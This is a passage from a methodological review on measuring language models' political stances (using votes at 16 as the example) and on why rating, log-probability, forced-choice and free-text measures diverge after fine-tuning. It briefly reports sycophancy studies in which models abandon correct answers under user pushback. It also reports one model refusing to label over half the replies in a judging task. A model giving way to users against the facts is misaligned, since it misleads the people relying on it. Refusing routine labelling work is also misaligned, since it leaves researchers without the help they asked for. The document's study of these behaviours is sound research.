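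The researchers calculated that this bias accounted for 81% to 90% of the variation between models, compared with 9% to 16% of the variation between people. Some models tended to agree and others to disagree. Among the open-weight models, which had 1 to 70 billion parameters, larger ones were only slightly less biased. The ten proprietary models were less biased than the open-weight ones, but still more biased than people overall.

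These percentages describe how models differ from one another. If most models have similar personalities, bias will account for most of the variation between them even if each model's bias is small. A test of fine-tuning compares a model with its earlier version, so bias matters only if training changes it. Such a change would be easy to mistake for a change in stance. If training raised $b$ by 0.5 and left $c$ unchanged, a questionnaire with only statements in favour of votes at 16 would show support rising by 0.25, and one with only statements against would show it falling by the same amount.

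Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, reached a different conclusion about the direction of the bias. Braun gave five models classification tasks based on legal texts, such as deciding whether a contract clause was valid, and compared their choices between two neutral options with their answers to Yes or No questions, including "Do you agree that..." and "Do you disagree that..." versions. In English, all five models answered "no" to the agree version more often than they chose the corresponding neutral option. Four of them also often answered "no" to the disagree version, so Braun concluded that models lean towards the word "no", whether it expresses agreement or disagreement with the statement.

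The study's counts fit acquiescence better than a pull towards "no". Braun compared the number of "no" answers to the disagree version with the picks of the second neutral option, but a "no" to that version supports the first option. Comparing the two Yes-or-No versions avoids this problem. Llama 3.1 8B answered "yes" to 67% of the agree questions and 59% of the disagree questions about the same texts. A consistent model's two shares would add up to 100%, but these add up to 126%, a lean towards "yes" of 26 percentage points. The same calculation gives a lean towards "yes" of 20 to 30 points for three of the other models and almost none for GPT-4o. "Yes" also came first in every prompt, so its position may explain part of the lean.

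Reverse wording doesn't remove every error, because the end of the scale can cut off part of the bias. Suppose a model's leaning is 1.5 and its pull towards agreement is 1. The original statement should get 3 + 1.5 + 1 = 5.5, but it gets 5, the highest possible rating. The negation gets 3 − 1.5 + 1 = 2.5. The formula then gives a leaning of (5 − 2.5) / 2 = 1.25 instead of 1.5.

The reversed statement may also not be an exact opposite. A model that favours voting at 17 could reasonably disagree with both "The voting age should be lowered to 16" and "The voting age should stay at 18", and the formula would treat this as a tendency to disagree. Adding "not" is logically safer, but a model may mishandle the negation. Huang and colleagues rewrote their statements in six ways, two that reversed the meaning and four that preserved it. Depending on the type of rewrite, the answers were inconsistent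 with the change in meaning, or lack of change, in up to 27.0% of the pairs with clear answers for the smaller Gemma 3 model and up to 14.3% for the larger Qwen3 model. When a model agrees with both a statement and its negation, the ratings don't show whether it missed the "not" or agrees with everything.

### The direction of the scale

When "strongly agree" is the last option, a bias towards agreement looks the same as a bias towards the last option. Didenko and colleagues cite work by Rupprecht and colleagues in which models tended to choose later options. They also note that people tend to favour early options when they read a list and late ones when they hear it, so human surveys can't simply be used to predict what models will do.

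A researcher can separate agreement from position by asking both wordings with the scale in both directions. Let $a$ be the pull towards agreement and $q$ the pull towards the last option. All the ratings below use 5 for strong agreement, whichever way the prompt listed the scale:

| Statement | "Strongly agree" last | "Strongly agree" first |
|---|---|---|
| Should be lowered | $3 + c + a + q$ = 4.2 | $3 + c + a - q$ = 3.6 |
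| Should not be lowered | $3 - c + a + q$ = 3.4 | $3 - c + a - q$ = 2.8 |

The leaning $c$ is half the difference between the two rows' averages, or 0.4. The position effect $q$ is half the difference between the columns' averages, or 0.3. The pull towards agreement $a$ is the overall average minus 3, or 0.5. The bias of 0.8 in the earlier example was therefore partly acquiescence and partly a preference for the end of the list.

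If flipping the scale renumbers the options so that 1 means "strongly agree", then $q$ includes any preference for particular digits. Using only words for the options avoids this. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025) uses answers from "Very much like me" to "Not like me at all", listed in both directions. *Psychometric Item Validation Using Virtual Respondents with Trait-Response Mediators* (2025) also uses only words. It asks each item once in each direction and averages the two ratings, which cancels $q$ but doesn't show how large it is.

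Some researchers flip the scale only as a check. *Stance Drift* (2026) kept the order that most questionnaires use, from positive to negative, and treated any effect of it as part of how people really communicate. Reversing the order changed its overall result only from 0.570 to 0.584, but individual items could have moved much further in opposite directions and cancelled out in the average. A researcher who studies one item, such as the voting age, therefore can't assume that the order has little effect on it.

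### Socially desirable answers

People sometimes give the answer they expect others to approve of. Training could produce similar behaviour in a model, for example if it rewarded sympathetic answers about young people's rights. Reversing the wording can't reveal this, because the model would agree that the voting age should be lowered and disagree that it shouldn't, just as a model with a consistent stance would. Flipping the scale wouldn't help either, because the model would choose the approved answer wherever it appeared.

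A better test is to ask for a rating of the same statement in different settings, such as an obvious opinion survey, a user's request for advice, and a prompt that describes an audience opposed to votes at 16. If the rating is high only in the survey, it probably reflects the survey setting. But if the model gives the approved answer in every setting, there is little reason to call that answer a distortion, because all of a model's stances come from training.

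### Are the steps equal?

Averaging ratings assumes that the step from "neither" to "agree" is as large as the step from "agree" to "strongly agree", which the labels don't guarantee. *Measuring the Unmeasurable?* (2025), a study of human surveys, describes research showing that almost any finding based on Likert scales can be reversed by resizing the steps without changing the order of the answers.

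Suppose a starting model always gives the voting-age item a 4. After fine-tuning, it answers 3 in 55% of replies and 5 in 45%. The mean falls from 4 to 3.9, so support seems to have weakened. But if "strongly agree" is two steps above "agree", it should count as 6, and the mean rises to 4.35. Probability weighting doesn't solve this, because it uses the same numbers for the labels.

Some changes in the mean rating keep their sign under any rescaling that preserves the order of the labels. In the example with three scoring methods, the fine-tuned model was at least as likely as the starting model to give a rating of 2 or more, 3 or more, 4 or more, and 5, so its mean can't be lower, whatever the distances between the labels. A researcher can check this on real data by comparing the two models' shares of ratings at or above each of these four thresholds. If one model is ahead at some thresholds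 and behind at others, the sign of the change depends on how far apart the labels are.

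## Do the measures agree with one another and with what the model writes?

Counterbalancing, reverse wording and probability weighting make a stance score more stable, but a stable score can still measure the wrong thing. The voting-age item has no right answer, so a researcher can only judge the score by comparing it with something else. Researchers use five yardsticks:

| Yardstick | What it can show | What it can't show |
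|---|---|---|
| Another measure | Whether a result depends on one format | Which measure is right when they differ |
| Free-text answers | Whether the score matches what a user would read | What the model would write in reply to a different prompt |
| Behaviour in ordinary use | Whether the score predicts what the model does for users | Much about one item, because few requests touch on it |
| Human survey data | Whether a method reproduces people's answers | Whether the model takes the same side itself |
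| Items with known answers | Whether a read-out recovers what the model knows | Whether it works equally well for opinions |

Agreement between two measures is weak evidence if they share a bias. A forced choice and a letter log-probability come from the same prompt, so a bias towards one option will affect both. Agreement between a rating and an essay is more convincing because they have less in common.

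### Items with known answers

Ivanova, Sathe and colleagues (2024), in *Elements of World Knowledge (EWOK)*, compared probabilities, ratings and choices on questions about everyday facts. In one item, a piano stands in front of Ali, who turns left in one context ($C_1$) and right in the other ($C_2$). One sentence then puts the piano on Ali's right ($T_1$) and another puts it on Ali's left ($T_2$). A model gets full marks if

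$$P(T_1 \mid C_1) > P(T_1 \mid C_2) \quad\text{and}\quad P(T_2 \mid C_2) > P(T_2 \mid C_1)$$

In the rating version, the model rated from 1 to 5 how much sense each of the four combinations made. In the choice version, it picked the context that better fitted a sentence. Tied ratings earned half marks, so a model that always returned the same number scored 50%.

The researchers tested 20 models with up to 70 billion parameters. Log-probabilities gave the most accurate results for nearly all of them. The best model scored 80% by that method, and people scored 95%. Many models gave the same rating to everything, which becomes obvious when ties count as wrong:

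| Model | Log-probabilities | Ratings, with ties counted as wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 77.5% | 59% |
| MPT 30B | 75.7% | 31.0% |
| Falcon 40B | 78.3% | 21.6% |
| MPT 7B | 73.3% | 2.1% |
| Falcon 7B | 72.3% | 0.3% |

In a pilot study with 30 people, ratings and choices correlated at 0.96, so the questions don't explain the gap. The smaller models had information that their ratings didn't show. On opinion items, a long run of 3s could likewise come from a model that can't use the scale.

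These models are old, though, and 14 of the 20 were base models, so current chat models should handle a rating scale much better. The method that did best here transfers poorly to opinions, because the probability of a sentence that states an opinion may depend mostly on how often people write it.

### Human survey data

Ahnert and colleagues, whose models had to predict the answers of real survey respondents, used those people's actual answers as the standard. They collected 32 million simulated responses from ten models and scored the eight methods with the macro-averaged F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives rare answers as much weight as common ones. The table shows how much three of the methods gained over plain first-token probabilities:

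| Method | US vote, 2016 | German vote, 2017 | German vote, 2025 | US opinions, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First token restricted to valid options | 0.082 | 0.051 | 0.066 (not significant) | −0.032 |
| Generated choice restricted to valid options | 0.148 | 0.242 | 0.218 | 0.015 (not significant) |
| Free reply, classified afterwards | 0.127 | 0.215 | 0.184 | 0.037 |

For votes, generating an answer worked much better than reading first-token probabilities, but it made little difference for opinions on a five-point scale. Part of the gain came from following the format, since the researchers counted invalid responses as wrong.

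Ahnert and colleagues point out that they aimed to simulate people, not to evaluate the model. The best method for predicting a person's answer may not be the best one for measuring the model's own stance. For example, a model might correctly predict that a conservative pensioner opposes votes at 16, yet support the policy whenever a user asks for its own view.

Other studies ask a model for its own answers and compare them with a population's. A close match doesn't validate the measure, because a biased measure can produce answers close to the population's by accident. Khan and Casper (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, tested whether the similarity between a model's answers and a culture's comes from the model or from the test. According to *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?*, they found that trivial format changes could shift the answers more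 than the differences between cultures did.

### Ratings and written answers

*When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* tested models on the same 144 scenarios in two formats. In each scenario, a government limits a right, for example by detaining people without charge after a surge in threats. The model either rated the action from 1 (strongly reject) to 5 (strongly endorse) or wrote a paragraph about it, which GPT-4.1 then rated on the same scale. Across eight languages, the ratings from the two formats matched closely for Qwen 2.5 72B and poorly for Llama 3.3 70B.

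Four graduate students also rated 20 of the scenarios, with an average of 2.86. The published gaps between the models and the students give these averages for six of the eleven models:

| Model | Average rating | Average of written answers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.00 | 2.26 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3.00 | 3.16 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 3.00 | 3.48 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 2.95 | 2.63 |
| GPT-4o | 3.20 | 3.04 |
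| Llama 4 Maverick | 3.10 | 3.71 |

All eleven models had average ratings between 2.90 and 3.25, while their written answers ranged from 2.26 to 3.71. Claude Sonnet 4 and Mistral Large 2, for example, look identical by their ratings, but their written answers are 1.2 points apart, with Claude mostly rejecting the restrictions and Mistral leaning towards accepting them.

The researchers instead emphasise that no model differed significantly from the students in its ratings, but nine did in writing. This is weaker evidence, because three models were further from the students in their ratings than in writing, including GPT-4o (0.34 against 0.18). The test of the written answers may also have had more data, since the averages are consistent with one rating and five written answers per scenario. The students also disagreed with one another, with personal averages from 2.10 to 3.60.

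Other comparisons have found even less agreement. *STONIC* (2026) presented 5,144 situations to 35 model configurations through four interfaces, including ratings, choices and free text. A model might endorse one response when rating it alone, pick another when it has to choose, and write mainly about a different consideration in free text. In the same study, Didenko and colleagues report a median rank correlation of 0.04 between a model's values on a standard questionnaire and the values expressed in its free text, though this rests on only 14 cases.

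### Questionnaires and everyday replies

*Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* gets closer to ordinary use than a paragraph about a test scenario does, because it measures the probability a model assigns to replies to everyday requests. The researchers first gave eight open-weight models long and short versions of questionnaires about their values and personality. They then took 104 real queries from chat logs and advice forums, each with five candidate replies, and calculated the log-probability of every reply. A model's score for a value such as benevolence is the average log-probability of the replies that express it.

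The replies and their labels came from *Value Portrait* (2025), in which people rated how close each reply was to their own thinking. A reply counts as expressing benevolence if people who care more about benevolence tended to rate it as closer. The researchers chose this indirect method after they had GPT-4o write replies that were each meant to express a particular value, and only 11.25% matched the intended value.

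Each method ranks the values and traits from strongest to weakest. These are the average correlations between the rankings:

| Comparison | Values | Personality |
|---|---|---|
| Long and short questionnaire | 0.74 | 0.77 |
| Long questionnaire and reply probabilities | 0.31 | 0.26 |
| Short questionnaire and reply probabilities | 0.28 | 0.11 |

For individual models, the correlation between the long personality questionnaire and the replies ranged from −0.50 to 0.90. With only five traits to rank, much of that spread could be due to chance.

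One explanation is that the questionnaires misdescribe the models. People's questionnaire answers did predict which replies they identified with, so the two methods can measure related things. The models could also identify the topic of a questionnaire item much more easily than that of a reply. The researchers made the personality items less obvious, for example by replacing "is talkative" with a description of someone who keeps conversations going. This cut the share of variation in ratings explained by the intended trait from 49% to 24%, so some of the models' consistency came from recognising the trait. Any model can just as easily recognise the voting-age item as a request for a political opinion.

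The reply probabilities may also be a poor measure. The score adds up the log-probabilities of every token, so it depends on a reply's length and style as well as its values. Dividing by length didn't close the gap, but it can't remove the effect of style. The candidate replies were fixed in advance, so the method doesn't show what a model would write on its own.

The two methods also gave different results when the prompt assigned the model a persona. The researchers told seven models to answer as a young person, a right-wing person and so on, then compared the resulting shift in values with real differences between groups in Europe. On a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation, the long questionnaire averaged 0.60 and the reply probabilities averaged −0.03. The reply probabilities scored 0.65 for the left-wing persona and −0.69 for the right-wing one, which could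 happen if both personas shifted the replies in roughly the same direction. A questionnaire can therefore show a convincing change that hardly appears in everyday replies.

There is less evidence on behaviour. Didenko and colleagues cite one study in which a model's measured values correlated at only about 0.1 to 0.3 with its ratings of related actions, and another in which a model's measured values correlated below 0.3 with its choices in a donation task.

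The choice of items matters as well as the format. Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, gave 66 models 75 policy questions from Smartvote, a Swiss questionnaire, and also had them vote on real Swiss referendums. The models came out nearest to left-wing parties on the policy questions but nearest to centrist parties on the referendums. Two models voted no on 83% to 94% of the referendums, whether the proposal was progressive or conservative. Barmettler interprets this as aversion to change, but a bias towards the word "no" would produce the same votes. The two measures could also disagree without either being wrong, since a model could support a change to the voting age in principle and still vote against a particular bill.

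### Changes of answer under pressure

These comparisons all concern the level of a score, but a test of fine-tuning needs measures that agree about changes. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (Huang and Zhang, 2026) studied a change within a conversation, when a model gives way to a user. Models judged whether the actions in 240 short moral stories were wrong. The researchers then replayed each answer, added a line of pushback from the user and requested a new answer. They measured how much more often the verdict flipped with the pushback than without it. The new answer took one of three forms: a free reply ending in a verdict, a yes or no, or a choice between lettered options.

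The formats ranked ten models similarly by how much they gave way when the user stated the opposite opinion, with rank correlations of 0.78 to 0.93. The correlations fell to between 0.30 and 0.63 when the user only questioned the answer. The yes-or-no and lettered formats also shrank the effect of questioning more than the effect of a stated opinion. A read-out that tracks one cause of change well can therefore still track another badly.

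Pressure also changed the bias of the yes-or-no format. As in Huang's study of moral dilemmas, the researchers asked each question in two opposite forms, here whether the action was wrong and whether it was acceptable. Taking both questions together, the models clearly shifted towards "no" in 37 of the 90 combinations of model and pushback, in one case by 26 percentage points, and towards "yes" in nine. If the researchers had asked only one of the questions, they would have counted part of this shift as a change of verdict.

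On arithmetic problems, where the right answer is known, the free replies also showed why a model changed its answer. Under most kinds of polite pushback, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote out its calculation in 70% to 91% of replies, up from 15% without pushback, and most of those replies ended with the right answer. Claude Haiku 4.5 usually changed its answer without showing any work, and abandoned right answers more readily than wrong ones when the user stated an opinion. Counting changed letters would not distinguish these two behaviours.

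### Do forced formats exaggerate or flatten positions?

Critics of forced formats disagree about the direction of the error. Some think these formats exaggerate a model's stance, because they record a side for a model that would otherwise write a balanced answer. Tam explains the left-wing lean in earlier studies this way. Didenko and colleagues mention a spot check in which five of six free-text answers by GPT-4 favoured neither side, although the test allowed only two options. In *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), Mistral 7B had the highest bias of the models tested when it had to pick an answer to ambiguous questions (16.4%) and the lowest when it could answer freely (1.4%).

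Other researchers think forced formats make models' positions look weaker than they are. After averaging out the effects of option order, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that models' survey answers were close to random. Didenko and colleagues also cite work in which models resembled particular cultures more strongly when they could answer freely. They class this as evidence that forced formats inflate positions, but it supports the opposite view, since the resemblance was weaker in the forced format. The human-rights ratings fit this view too, because all the models were near the midpoint until they wrote their answers out. Didenko and colleagues also cite a third group of researchers, who found that multiple-choice and open answers were fairly consistent.

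These findings are compatible, because the error depends on what a model does when it can't stay neutral. Let $q$ be the share of free replies that take a side and $m$ their average direction, from −1 (all against) to 1 (all in favour). Let $f$ be the average direction of the forced picks that replace balanced replies. If forcing leaves the other replies unchanged, then

$$S_{\text{free}} = qm, \qquad S_{\text{forced}} = qm + (1-q)f$$

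Forced choice can overstate or understate the support a model shows in its free replies. Suppose 25% of a model's free replies support votes at 16, 5% oppose them and 70% are balanced, which gives a free-text score of 0.20. If the model picks Agree in 90% of the cases where its free reply would have been balanced, $f$ is 0.8 and the forced score is 0.76. If it picks Agree in only 40% of them, perhaps because it tends to pick the more cautious option, $f$ is −0.2 and the forced score is 0.06.

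Averaging can also make strong answers look neutral. In the gender-bias study, one model's extreme stereotyped ratings almost exactly offset its extreme ratings in the opposite direction, so the average was near zero. The average human-rights ratings near 3 could likewise hide strong views on individual scenarios. To tell whether a format pulls answers toward the middle, a researcher has to look at each item as well as the overall mean.

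### Is free text the right standard?

*Framing the Narrative* argues for free text on the usual grounds that it resembles how people use chatbots and doesn't impose an agree-or-disagree format. But researchers have to turn free text into a number before they can compare it with anything else, and they usually need another model to act as judge.

In the human-rights study, GPT-4.1's labels exactly matched one human annotator's on 80% of 100 replies and another's on 62%. The annotators matched each other on only 56%, although they were within one point on 95%. They disagreed most often about GPT-4o's replies, giving the same label to only 18% of them. GPT-4.1 was therefore about as reliable a judge as a person, but a single label could easily be a point off. The choice of judge also matters, since Claude Sonnet 4, which the researchers tried first, refused to label more than half of the replies.

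A consistent error is worse than a random one because collecting more replies won't average it out. The judge in the gender-bias study was told to label any expression of uncertainty as "unknown", and it sometimes applied that label too readily. The low bias scores for free text may therefore come partly from the judge. A judge that was stricter with one model's writing style than with another's could also create a difference between their scores.

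Free text is also expensive to measure precisely. If a judge's ratings of replies to the voting-age item have a standard deviation of 1 on a five-point scale, detecting a shift of 0.2 with 80% probability takes

$$n \approx \frac{15.7 \times 1^2}{0.2^2} \approx 390$$

replies from each model. If the judge labels 30% of the replies that take a side as neutral, the shift shrinks to about 0.14, and the number rises to about 800. The human-rights study drew five replies per scenario, which is reasonable for an average over 144 scenarios but far too few for a claim about one of them.

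The prompt affects free-text answers as much as questionnaire answers. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) found that wording, language, answer format and elicitation method could all move a model's position on a political chart. In the human-rights study, GPT-3.5's written answers averaged 2.82 in Spanish and 4.6 in Hindi. Telling models to defend either individual rights or government authority moved their English answers by an average of 3.10 points out of a possible 4. Gemma 3 27B went from 2.27 without such an instruction to nearly 5 when told to defend government authority, while Claude Sonnet 4 reached only 2.4.

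A model's stance may also differ between kinds of free text. A user might ask a chatbot for its opinion on the voting age, a summary of the debate or a draft letter to a member of parliament, and the model could support votes at 16 in one and stay neutral in another. Forced picks can fail to predict what a model writes in essays, as happened with GPT-3.5 on the Political Compass Test. To show that the picks are wrong about the model's stance, a researcher would also have to explain why essays, rather than direct answers to a question, should define that stance.

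## Why can the measures move in opposite directions after fine-tuning?

Fine-tuning rarely changes only a model's stance. The model may also start to choose a different answer letter more often, write "yes" instead of "Yes", open its replies differently or spread probability more evenly across the answers. These changes affect each measure differently, so the same training can raise one stance score and lower another.

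These side effects arise because ordinary instruction tuning makes the tokens of example replies more probable. Chatterjee, Renduchintala and colleagues explain in *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization* (2025) that the usual loss, the quantity that training reduces, counts every token of the reply and none of the prompt. A reply that begins "yes, 16-year-olds should vote" therefore teaches a lower-case opening as well as an opinion. The researchers suspect that this loss makes models overfit to common patterns in the replies. When they gave the reply tokens moderate instead of full weight, small changes to the prompt affected the models less.

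If a model has a single stance $s$ on an item, and read-out $k$ adds a bias $b_k$ of its own, the change in that read-out's score is

$$\Delta S_k = \Delta s + \Delta b_k$$

If fine-tuning raises a model's support for votes at 16 by 0.3 but lowers the bias of the letter read-out by 0.5, the letter score falls by 0.2, while the score from a read-out with unchanged bias rises by 0.3. When the stance changes only a little, a slightly larger opposing change in bias is enough to reverse the sign of the measured change, so opposite signs are most likely where training barely affected the stance. The worked examples below use invented numbers.

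### A new preference for one letter

In this example, fine-tuning doubles the model's leaning towards votes at 16 but gives it a strong bias towards the letter B. The first two rows split the letter log-odds into content and bias, and the other rows are calculated from them.

| | Starting model | Fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Leaning towards support | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Bias towards A | 0.2 | −1.0 |
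| Log-odds of support when it is option A | 0.6 | −0.2 |
| Log-odds of support when it is option B | 0.2 | 1.8 |
| Support in picks at temperature 0, both orders | 100% | 50% |
| Support in picks at temperature 1, both orders | 59.8% | 65.4% |

A researcher who always lists support as option A would see the score fall from 0.6 to −0.2 and conclude that the model had switched from support to opposition. Averaging the scores from both orders gives the correct result, a rise from 0.4 to 0.8.

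Even with counterbalancing, if the researcher counts picks, the direction of the change can depend on the sampling temperature. At temperature 0, only the sign of the log-odds in each order matters. The starting model picks support in both orders, but the fine-tuned model picks option B in both, so its support drops to 50%. At temperature 1, the size of the log-odds matters too, and the large gain when support is option B outweighs the loss when it is option A, so support rises. The change in support switches from negative to positive at a temperature just under 0.5.

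To confirm this mechanism, the researcher can look at the log-odds of A over B in each order. Here they fall from 0.6 to −0.2 in one order and from −0.2 to −1.8 in the other. A change in stance alone would have moved them by equal amounts in opposite directions. The evidence is stronger if the log-odds of A also fall on unrelated items, such as a choice between two recipes.

Training data can cause such a shift. In *Strengthened Symbol Binding Makes Large Language Models Reliable Multiple-Choice Selectors*, Xue, Hu and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama 2 models to answer exam questions with a letter. The 13-billion-parameter version favoured B after training on MMLU, but picked B much less often than the other letters after training on CommonsenseQA. The right answers were spread roughly evenly over the letters in the CommonsenseQA training set but not in MMLU's, which may explain the difference.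 But each model took the test that matched its training, so the test questions may also have contributed.

At temperature 0, a new letter bias locks a model onto one letter only on items where the bias is larger than the model's leaning. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (Ok, Park and Lee, 2026) reports a similar pattern in 41 models on 12 tests with right answers. Rotating each question's options through every position changed the model's choice mostly on questions where the two leading options were close in probability. In the median case, a question with a changing answer had a smaller gap between those options than one with a stable answer about 85% of the time. We should therefore expect false reversals mainly on items where the model leaned only weakly.

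The overall share of As is a poor way to check whether a bias has changed. Ok and colleagues show that the imbalance in this share depends on both how many questions have changing answers and how strongly those answers lean towards particular letters. Suppose a starting model is locked on 40% of two-option items, and three quarters of its locked items are on A. Counting both orders, it picks A 60% of the time. If fine-tuning reduces the locked items to 20% but puts them all on A, the share of As is still 60%, even though half as many items are locked.

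### A new spelling

Training can also move probability from one spelling of an answer to another. Here are the probabilities of four possible first tokens when a model answers whether it supports votes at 16:

| | Starting model | Fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| yes | 0.02 | 0.40 |
| No | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| no | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| Log-odds, capitalised words only | 0.41 | −0.41 |
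| Log-odds, both spellings added up | 0.37 | 0.69 |

The capitalised words suggest that the model now opposes votes at 16, but the sums, which measure stance better, show that its support has grown. At temperature 0 the model's answer doesn't change, because the most probable token means yes both before and after fine-tuning.

The arithmetic of training shows how this can happen. If training could adjust each logit directly, one small step of size $\eta$ towards the token $y$ would change the logit of token $i$ by

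$$\Delta z_i = \eta\,(\mathbb{1}[i = y] - p_i)$$

where $\mathbb{1}[i=y]$ is 1 for the target token and 0 for every other. Suppose the target is "yes". Its logit rises by $0.98\eta$, the logit of "Yes" falls by $0.30\eta$, and the logit of "No" falls by $0.20\eta$. The capitalised log-odds therefore fall by $0.10\eta$, even though the training reply was a yes. In a real model, the tokens share parameters, so training on "yes" may also raise "Yes", and the net effect can go either way.

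In one condition of the animal experiments in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, training moved the main measure of preference towards sloths over lemurs, but the measure using lower-case names moved the other way.

The researcher can confirm a change of spelling by comparing the probability of every variant before and after training. If "yes" has also replaced "Yes" in answers to questions such as "Is Paris in France?", the model has learned a style of writing. If the summed log-odds on the voting age also keep their sign when the researcher adds more variants, the change of spelling explains why the measures disagree.

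### Flatter ratings

A model may also become less certain. Suppose the starting model's ratings of the voting-age item are concentrated on 4 and 5, and fine-tuning spreads them over the whole scale:

| Rating | Starting model | Fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (strongly disagree) | 0 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.15 |
| 4 | 0.90 | 0.20 |
| 5 (strongly agree) | 0.10 | 0.45 |
| Commonest rating | 4 | 5 |
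| Mean rating | 4.1 | 3.8 |

The most common rating rises from 4 to 5, while the mean falls from 4.1 to 3.8. Neither number describes the change well. The model strongly agrees more often, but it now disagrees in a fifth of its replies, and the share of replies that agree at all falls from 100% to 65%. The mean would rise slightly instead of falling if "strongly agree" counted as 6 rather than 5.

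Certainty affects log-odds in a similar way. If the log-odds of Yes fall from 5 to 2, the model still answers Yes 88% of the time at temperature 1 and every time at temperature 0. The drop looks like a large loss of support, but the count of Yes answers at temperature 0 doesn't change. On an item the model firmly opposed, the same loss of certainty would look like a large gain in support.

Flattening should therefore push high scores down and low scores up, whatever the items are about. Researchers can look for this pattern across many items, including factual ones where the model has no reason to change its answer. Probabilities are better than sampled replies for this check because sampling noise can look like flattening. If a starting score is high by luck, a second measurement will tend to be lower even if training did nothing.

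*Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (Terry, 2026) reports that political ratings spread out after training on favourite teams alone. The scoring method could have distorted the spread, because it kept only the five most probable tokens and rescaled their probabilities, although the scale had ten digits. This discards almost nothing when nearly all the probability is on one digit, but it may discard several ratings when the distribution is flat.

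Other training methods make models more certain. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model to give a chosen answer a higher probability than a rejected one. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) found in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* that DPO made models highly confident in their answers to opinion questions, whichever mixture of opinions the training data contained. Log-odds can therefore grow because the training method rewards confidence, even if the model doesn't change sides.

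### Fewer replies that begin with an answer

Fine-tuning on long, conversational replies may reduce the answer mass. Suppose that before training, counting all spellings, the model begins its reply with Yes 55% of the time and No 25% of the time. After training, it begins with Yes 20% of the time and No 15% of the time, and most replies begin with words such as "That" or "There". The bare-token log-odds fall from 0.79 to 0.29. But the lettered version of the item, with its strict instruction to reply with A or B, may still have a high answer mass and show growing support.

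The replies that begin with other words could support either side. If $p_Y$ and $p_N$ are the probabilities of Yes and No, counting all the other replies first as No and then as Yes gives the limits for the log-odds of support:

$$\log\frac{p_Y}{1-p_Y} \;\le\; L \;\le\; \log\frac{1-p_N}{p_N}$$

The range is 0.20 to 1.10 for the starting model and −1.39 to 1.73 for the fine-tuned model. The true change could be anything from −2.5 to +1.5, so the measured fall of 0.5 doesn't show whether the true value rose or fell.

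According to *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023), the uncounted probability can't change which answer wins if it is smaller than the gap between the two leading answers. This condition holds for the starting model, with 0.20 uncounted and a gap of 0.30, but not for the fine-tuned model, with 0.65 uncounted and a gap of 0.05.

*Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* has a rule for the same problem. Its training made typical replies more probable and rare ones less probable, which lowered the probability of both animals' names as the first word. The study treated its open-question scores as unusable if the part of the log-probability common to both names had fallen by more than 0.45. A drop of 0.45 makes the names about a third less likely on average.

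Training can also increase the answer mass, which can be just as misleading. Fernandes, Biedenkapp and colleagues (2025), in *A Llama walks into the 'Bar'*, fine-tuned small Llama models on questions from the American bar exam. Training on one example per legal subject reduced Llama 3 8B's unreadable replies from 30.5% to 12.5% and raised its average accuracy from 35.8% to 46.1%. If unreadable replies were counted as wrong, its accuracy on the readable ones rose only from about 51% to 53%. Most of the apparent gain in legal knowledge would then come from following the format more often. A stance score that counts unreadable replies as neutral could likewise move away from neutral with no change in opinion.

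To find out whether a change in answer mass caused the disagreement, the researcher has to sample full replies from both models and classify them. If the replies that no longer begin with Yes still support votes at 16, the probability lost from Yes has distorted the bare-token score.

### A weaker or stronger tendency to agree

Ratings of a single statement also depend on acquiescence. Suppose fine-tuning raises a model's leaning towards votes at 16 from 0.4 to 0.6 rating points, but reduces its pull towards agreement from 0.8 to 0.2:

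| | Starting model | Fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| "The voting age should be lowered to 16" | 4.2 | 3.8 |
| "The voting age should not be lowered to 16" | 3.4 | 2.6 |
| Stance score from the first statement | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Stance score from the pair | 0.2 | 0.3 |

The first statement alone shows falling support, but the pair shows rising support. A forced choice between "Lower it to 16" and "Keep it at 18" could also show a rise, because the model can pick either option without agreeing with a statement. The fall in both ratings indicates that acquiescence has changed. If only the stance had changed, one rating would have gone up and the other down by the same amount.

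There is good evidence that training can change how a model reacts to wording. *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?* (2023) compared Llama 2 base models with chat versions trained on human feedback. The base models were more likely to change their answers when the researchers reworded a question in a way that encourages people to agree. The chat models were often more sensitive to changes that don't bias people. In 23 of the 29 comparisons where such changes had a significant effect on both kinds of model, the effect was larger in the chat model.

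Fine-tuning can also make a model more sensitive to hints in the prompt. In *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026), the aligned versions of four of five base models switched to the answer favoured by a hint on about 25 to 500 times as many question pairs as the base versions did. A statement the model has to rate may act as a weak hint, though the study didn't test that.

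*Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) found that some current models lean strongly towards yes and others strongly towards no, so guessing the direction of the change would be unsafe.

### Training in one answer format

The mechanisms so far distort the measurement of a single stance. But training may also teach the model something it uses only in the format of the training examples. If the examples are lettered political questions, the letter score may move while the bare-token score stays the same or moves the other way.

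The clearest evidence comes from questions with right answers. In *Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) rewrote exam questions in four formats and fine-tuned copies of the 9-billion-parameter GLM4 model. They trained one copy only on multiple-choice questions and another on every question in all four formats, which gave the second copy about twice as many training examples.

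| Accuracy | Before training | Multiple choice only | All four formats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 47.7% | 53.2% | 52.7% |
| True or false | 62.6% | 63.5% | 77.5% |
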